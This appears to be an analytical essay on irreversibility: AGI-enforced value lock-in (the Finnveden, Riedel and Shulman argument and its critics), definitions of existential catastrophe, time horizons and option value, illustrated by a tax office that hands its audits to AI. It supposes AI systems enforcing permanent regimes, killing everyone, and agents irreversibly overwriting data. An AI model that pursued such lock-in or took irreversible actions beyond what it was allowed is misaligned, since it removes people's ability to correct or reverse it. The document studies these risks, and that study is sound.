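In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution stable for an extremely long time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Their argument, as Forethought summarizes it, starts from a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever:

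1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by having every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the working copies, which learn as they go, still have the same goals.

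MacAskill compares step 4 to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The argument works by removing the ordinary causes of change one at a time. MacAskill's essay adds several that go beyond the constitution example.

| What usually ends a regime | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds don't age, and new medicine might greatly extend human lives |
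| The next generation has other values | Rulers could choose the values of the AI systems that succeed them |
| Soldiers and officials rebel | Machines built to obey replace them |
| Rivals conquer it | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Society eventually runs out of major inventions to make |

In the model of recovery as a chance event, each of these causes adds to h, here the yearly chance that the regime ends and society becomes free to change again. If each of the five adds 1%, a regime lasts 20 years on average. Removing four of them raises the average only to 100 years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the remaining causes must together add less than about 1 in 1.4 million per year. The argument therefore holds only if every cause of change is almost completely eliminated,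 including any that nobody has thought of.

A regime wouldn't have to achieve this at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. How long this lasts depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every period, it has a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which add up to 1,270 years, but it will fall eventually. If the chance instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. The average duration is infinite in both cases, so an infinite average doesn't show that a regime is permanent.

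"Locked in" may also be too strong a term. MacAskill points out that rulers with this much power could change society whenever they liked, but won't. Recovery might be quick if the rulers chose it, but it might never come for everyone else, who can't bring it about themselves, just as a family can't reinstate itself on a benefits register. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining a feature of society as locked in at a given time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less so afterwards. MacAskill accepts this definition but notes that it has no sharp threshold, because nobody has specified how large the reduction in uncertainty must be.

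The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson mainly argues that something can live forever without keeping the same values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world without a sudden jump in AI ability, and considers such a jump unlikely. Hanson estimates that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competing alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

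Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly answer the point about rot. Firms can't reload their founders, but an exact copy of an AGI's original state could expose later drift. However, the original would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and those in charge would have to keep consulting it after it began to disagree with them. Software also often stops working because the systems around it change, even when its own code doesn't, and a stored copy doesn't prevent that. The point about aliens is a reason not to say "forever", but it makes little practical difference, since a regime that lasted a billion years would outlast any time horizon people use.

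Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by Riedel.

### "Permanent" in existential catastrophe

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers anything that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition includes a time scale, so in both the loss is irreversible in the categorical sense.

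Definitions of existential catastrophe still need a baseline and a tolerance. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* asks how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to be existential, and whether the catastrophe must be a specific event. If a gradual decline counts, it may be impossible to say when the disturbance ended and recovery could have begun.

Human extinction is a terminal loss if the baseline is humanity, but it may not be if the baseline is a civilization of some kind. Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50%, provided that most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space at around 50%. On those guesses, the chance that the region stays empty is at most about 25%, so recovery is more likely than not, though it would be expected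 to take millions of years. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could cover a successor species, or even AI systems that had killed everyone, whereas Ord's definition refers to humanity.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys ways to define existential catastrophe precisely. A definition can be ex post, meaning it depends on how things turn out, or ex ante, meaning it depends on the prospects at the time. An ex ante definition can refer to a loss of expected value or of potential.

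These options give different answers when the chance of recovery starts at 5% and decays. If everything of value in the future depends on recovery, expected value falls by 37% on the day of the disturbance in every case. By an ex post standard, only the 37% of cases that never recover were catastrophes. If potential means the best future that people could still reach, it hardly changes at first, and strictly it never disappears because the chance of recovery never reaches zero.

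Prospects also worsen as time passes without recovery:

| Years without recovery | Chance of ever recovering, constant 1% | Chance of ever recovering, 5% and decaying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 20 | 100% | 31% |
| 50 | 100% | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.7% |

Two societies can look the same after a century without recovery, even if one is certain to recover eventually and the other almost certainly won't. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing what had happened to the means of recovery.

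*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without this model. It argues that failing to recover by an arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. A study that measures whether a society has recovered by year T should report only that. To call the loss irreversible, it must also explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed.

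They also define a quantity I, the probability that a catastrophe ends in a permanent loss, and warn that, despite its name, it isn't a physical measure of irreversibility. The risk of permanent loss through a catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by I. A safety measure can raise I and still reduce this risk, so I alone doesn't show whether the measure helped. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10% and I is 20%, which makes the risk 2%. If better safeguards prevent mainly the recoverable catastrophes, the probability of a catastrophe might fall to 4% while I rises to 40%. The risk is then 1.6%.

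The explanation that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for is short in the case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to attempt a recovery. It would be much longer if humanity survived under institutions run by AI. Anyone claiming that this arrangement was permanent would have to show why each of the ordinary causes of change, such as rebellion, rivalry and drifting values, would stay absent for as long as the arrangement was said to last.

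## Who chooses the time scale, and on what grounds

A claim that an arrangement is permanent covers all future time. Most claims of irreversibility cover a limited period, and someone has to choose its length before anyone can apply the horizon test. Scientists can measure or estimate the recovery time T, but the horizon H is how long people should have to wait for recovery, and nothing about an ice sheet or a database determines that.

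### Political and ethical horizons

In their review, Buhr and colleagues found two influential studies of climate tipping points that use a "political" horizon of decades (under a century) and an "ethical" horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The studies relate these periods to what a society could or should reasonably decide on.

With k = 2, a change counts as irreversible if recovery takes more than twice the chosen horizon. The cut-off is 100 years for a political horizon of 50 years, 2,000 years for an ethical horizon of 1,000 years, and 20,000 years for an ethical horizon of 10,000 years. Greenland's ice would take millennia to regrow, so its loss would probably count as reversible under the longest horizon.

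An ethical horizon can mean how far ahead people's concern extends or how long they can reasonably wait for recovery, and the two can be very different. Someone who cares about people living 1,000 years from now doesn't have to accept damage that lasts 1,000 years. The horizon test should therefore use how long people can reasonably wait. If it uses how far ahead their concern extends, people who care about the more distant future will, oddly, call fewer changes irreversible.

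The choice of time scale also affects whose losses count. Buhr and colleagues note that researchers may call a change reversible because it would reverse over centuries, while the people who manage an ecosystem think in years or decades. The melting of an ice sheet may be reversible on a geological time scale, but species that die out in the meantime don't come back, and calling the whole change reversible implies that they don't matter.

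Buhr and colleagues conclude that the choice of horizon should be open to democratic deliberation as well as academic debate. Democratic deliberation makes sense for losses that a whole society shares, although people not yet born can't take part. A company that loses only its own files can choose its own horizon.

### A 15-year recovery over four horizons

Suppose a national tax office hands its audits to an AI system, dismisses its auditors and closes the school that trained them. Rebuilding the old capacity would take 15 years. With k = 2, the horizon test gives these results:

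| Horizon | Length | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's quarter | 3 months | 6 months | Irreversible |
| An electoral term | 4 years | 8 years | Irreversible |
| A working life | 40 years | 80 years | Reversible |
| A century | 100 years | 200 years | Reversible |

The loss counts as irreversible if the chosen time scale is shorter than 7.5 years, and as reversible if it is longer. A minister thinking about the next election would therefore call it irreversible, while a historian would not.

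People who agree on the horizon may still disagree about whether a loss is reversible, because the result also depends on k. If k is 4, the cut-off for an electoral term rises to 16 years, and the minister would have to call the loss reversible too.

A multiple above 1 can also be harsh on individuals. An auditor who was 50 when the rebuilding started would be 65 when it finished. The natural horizon for this person is the 15 years of work they have left, but with k = 2 the cut-off is 30 years, so the loss counts as reversible even though it lasts for the rest of their career. If the horizon is already the longest wait someone can bear, k should be 1.

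### Incoherent, or relative to a purpose?

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Irreversibility is a neutral term in thermodynamics, but Buhr and colleagues argue that it has become a thick concept in research on human-caused environmental change. There it describes a change after which a system can't return to some baseline, and it usually implies that the change is bad. Writers also use it to convey urgency.

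A critic could argue that this makes the recovery-time definition incoherent. Whether the tax office can recover is a fact about the tax office, so it shouldn't depend on who is asking. But any change with a finite recovery time is irreversible on a short enough horizon and reversible on a long enough one. Someone who has already seen the recovery time can therefore pick a short horizon to cause alarm or a long one to reassure. On this view, the label adds no information about the system beyond the recovery time, only a value judgement that looks like a measurement.

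A defender could reply that many sound descriptions are relative to a purpose. A bridge can be strong enough for cars but not for trains, and calling it "strong enough" without specifying a load is incomplete rather than contradictory. The IPCC's definition calls a state irreversible "on a given time scale", which leaves a place for the missing information. Once someone has specified H and k, the facts alone determine whether the state counts as irreversible.

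The horizon test also ranks changes consistently. Whatever horizon is chosen, the test never classes one change as irreversible and another that takes longer to recover from as reversible. The ratio test can do this, as the two versions of a polluted Lake Superior showed.

The defender is right about complete claims, such as "irreversible over 20 years", but the critic is right that when people leave out the horizon, the claim still alarms readers without informing them. A thick term can still be useful. "Toxic" both describes and evaluates, and regulators can use it if they state a dose. Similarly, people can prevent much of the manipulation by choosing the horizon before they estimate the recovery time, and by publishing both.

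The value judgement still needs separate support. Sunstein points out that an irreversible change calls for special precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions.

### Does faster AI call for a shorter horizon?

AI changes quickly, which might seem to be a reason to shorten the time horizon. By the time the tax office had rebuilt its staff, AI systems would have gone through several generations, and the office might no longer need auditors with the old skills, in which case the recovery would be worth little.

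But a change in the office's needs is a reason to change the baseline, not the horizon. More frequent model releases don't shorten the lives of the people who bear the loss. An honest shopkeeper who has to compete with tax cheats for 15 years waits just as long whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

The speed of a change more clearly affects how long people have to decide what to do about it. If the office lost its auditors over two years instead of ten, rebuilding would still take 15 years, but ministers would have to decide sooner or slow the loss, as Railway slowed deletions by delaying them 48 hours.

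A shorter horizon is justified if there is a date by which people will need what they have lost. If the government plans to rewrite the tax code in five years and needs experienced auditors to advise on it, five years is a sensible horizon, and the loss is irreversible with k = 2. Fast progress in AI may bring more such dates forward, for instance if governments soon have to decide which public functions to hand over to AI. The horizon then depends on the date of the decision rather than on a general sense that everything is speeding up.

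### Starting from the decision

Buhr and colleagues quote the environmental ethicist Holmes Rolston III's maxim that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that leaves them unable to restore it "if we later wish". This shifts attention from the system's recovery time to what people will be able to choose.

Economists had already built a theory on that idea. In 1974, Claude Henry called a decision irreversible if it greatly narrows the range of later choices for a long time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* the same year. Sunstein describes their example, a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it now, they can still log it later, but logging it now rules out preservation. So while the forest's value is uncertain, it can be worth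 paying something to wait.

The value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value, or simply option value in finance. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, it exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting allows people to learn something about the outcome.

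*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a two-period example. A firm can build a factory for $800, which it can't recover. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year.

- If the firm builds now, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so the project is worth 1,100 − 800 = $300.
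- If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the project is worth 0.5 × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 = $386.

Waiting is worth $86 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales, because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that would lose money. This result depends on irreversibility. If the firm could sell the factory for the full $800 when the price fell, building now would be worth $414, and the firm would have no reason to wait.

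The value of waiting also depends on when the news arrives. The table extends Pindyck's example by keeping the price at $100 until then:

| News arrives after | Value of building now | Value of waiting for the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $300 | $386 |
| 2 years | $300 | $351 |
| 3 years | $300 | $319 |
| 4 years | $300 | $290 |

The firm should wait for news that is three years away but not for news that is four years away. The money spent on the factory is unrecoverable in every row, so the horizon test always gives the same result. The decision changes with the time until the information arrives.

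### A horizon and a multiple from the decision itself

The same reasoning applies to the tax office. Suppose the AI system does all the audits during a trial. The office can dismiss its auditors now, or keep them on standby for $10 million a year until the trial ends. The trial has a 20% chance of showing that the system is unreliable. If it does, auditors on standby could return to work at once. If the office had dismissed them, it would lose $20 million a year until it had rebuilt its staff.

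Let n be the length of the trial in years and T the recovery time. Leaving interest aside, keeping the auditors costs 10n and avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 × T, or 4T. The office should keep them if 4T is greater than 10n, which means

T > 2.5 · n

This has the same form as the horizon test, T > k · H. The horizon H is the time until the information arrives, and k is the yearly cost of waiting divided by the expected yearly loss. With a recovery time T of 15 years, the office should keep its auditors during any trial shorter than six years. If it could rebuild its staff in two years, it should dismiss them even for a one-year trial.

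The decision therefore supplies the two numbers that the IPCC's definition leaves open. They still involve value judgements, since someone has to put a price on unreliable audits, but people can argue about that price more directly than about a "time scale of interest". k can also be less than 1. If unreliable audits cost $100 million a year, k would be 0.5, and even a recovery shorter than the trial could justify waiting.

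Li applies the theory to AI systems that take actions themselves, and argues that systems built to maximize expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation and give too little weight to the options they close off. This is a fair warning about a system that compares only "act" with "never act". But waiting can have the highest expected value when it is included as an option, as it does in Pindyck's calculation. An AI agent could make the same comparison if its designers let it postpone an action and it could estimate what it would learn by waiting.

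### When waiting is the wrong choice

Sometimes people can learn only by committing themselves. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for waiting can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The tax office could face a similar problem if auditors on standby quietly corrected the AI system's mistakes, because the trial would not show how well the system works without them. Dismissing the auditors in one region would provide some of the missing information at a smaller risk.

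Precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein notes that the costs of measures against climate change can't be recovered, and that these measures may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. The tax office can't get back the $10 million it spends on a year of standby. If the AI system catches more fraud than people do, a slower rollout also leaves some tax permanently unpaid.

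Flexibility can even be undesirable. Sunstein notes that people sometimes pay to give it up. Ulysses gave it up by having his crew tie him to the mast. A government might deliberately narrow later choices by passing a law that automatically shuts down the audit system if its error rate exceeds a limit. It might do this because it doesn't trust future ministers to resist pressure from the supplier.

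There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more. Similarly, a better estimate of the loss from bad audits could change the tax office's decision more than a refined theory of the value of waiting.

### Lost options and irreplaceable things

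Sunstein distinguishes the economists' idea of irreversibility from a second meaning, in which any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. For example, the government can undo "using this land for a highway" by later removing the road, but it can't undo "using this land for a highway in May."

In the economic sense, an irreversible harm takes away options that people might want once they know more. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the response as paying a premium to keep things as they are while new information arrives.

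The other sense comes from environmental ethics and concerns unique things. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they mean that nothing else, including any sum of money, has the same kind of value. People still accept limits on what they will spend to protect tigers, so tigers are not infinitely valuable.

A long recovery time overlaps with both senses but matches neither, as four invented cases show:

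| Change caused by an AI system | Recovery time | Are important options lost? | Is something irreplaceable lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax office loses its auditors | 15 years | Yes | No |
| Voter registration goes offline on the last day to register | 1 day | Yes, for that election | Perhaps |
| An agent overwrites the only copy of a folder of spam | Infinite | No | No |
| An agent overwrites the last recordings of a dead language | Infinite | Yes | Yes |

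Recovery time is a fair guide to lost options when people need the lost thing continuously, as a tax office needs auditors, but it fails when they need it at a particular moment. If a voter registration website goes down just before the deadline, it may be back within a day, but anyone who missed the deadline because of the outage can't vote.

Options can also disappear before anything physical has changed. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals judge, on projects that agencies approve without studying the environmental effects. Breyer worried that officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is under way, whatever a later study finds. Similarly, ministers who had announced the savings from AI audits might refuse to rehire anyone after a failed trial. The school could reopen at any time, but a 15-year estimate would be too short if it assumed that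 rebuilding would start at once.

Recovery time is a poor guide for irreplaceable things. The spam and the recordings both have infinite recovery times, so the horizon test puts them in the same class. Someone has to judge what was worth keeping in order to separate them.

In a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court wrote that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". The loss of the auditors would be of long duration, but the harm to the tax office would be mostly lost revenue, which money can replace.
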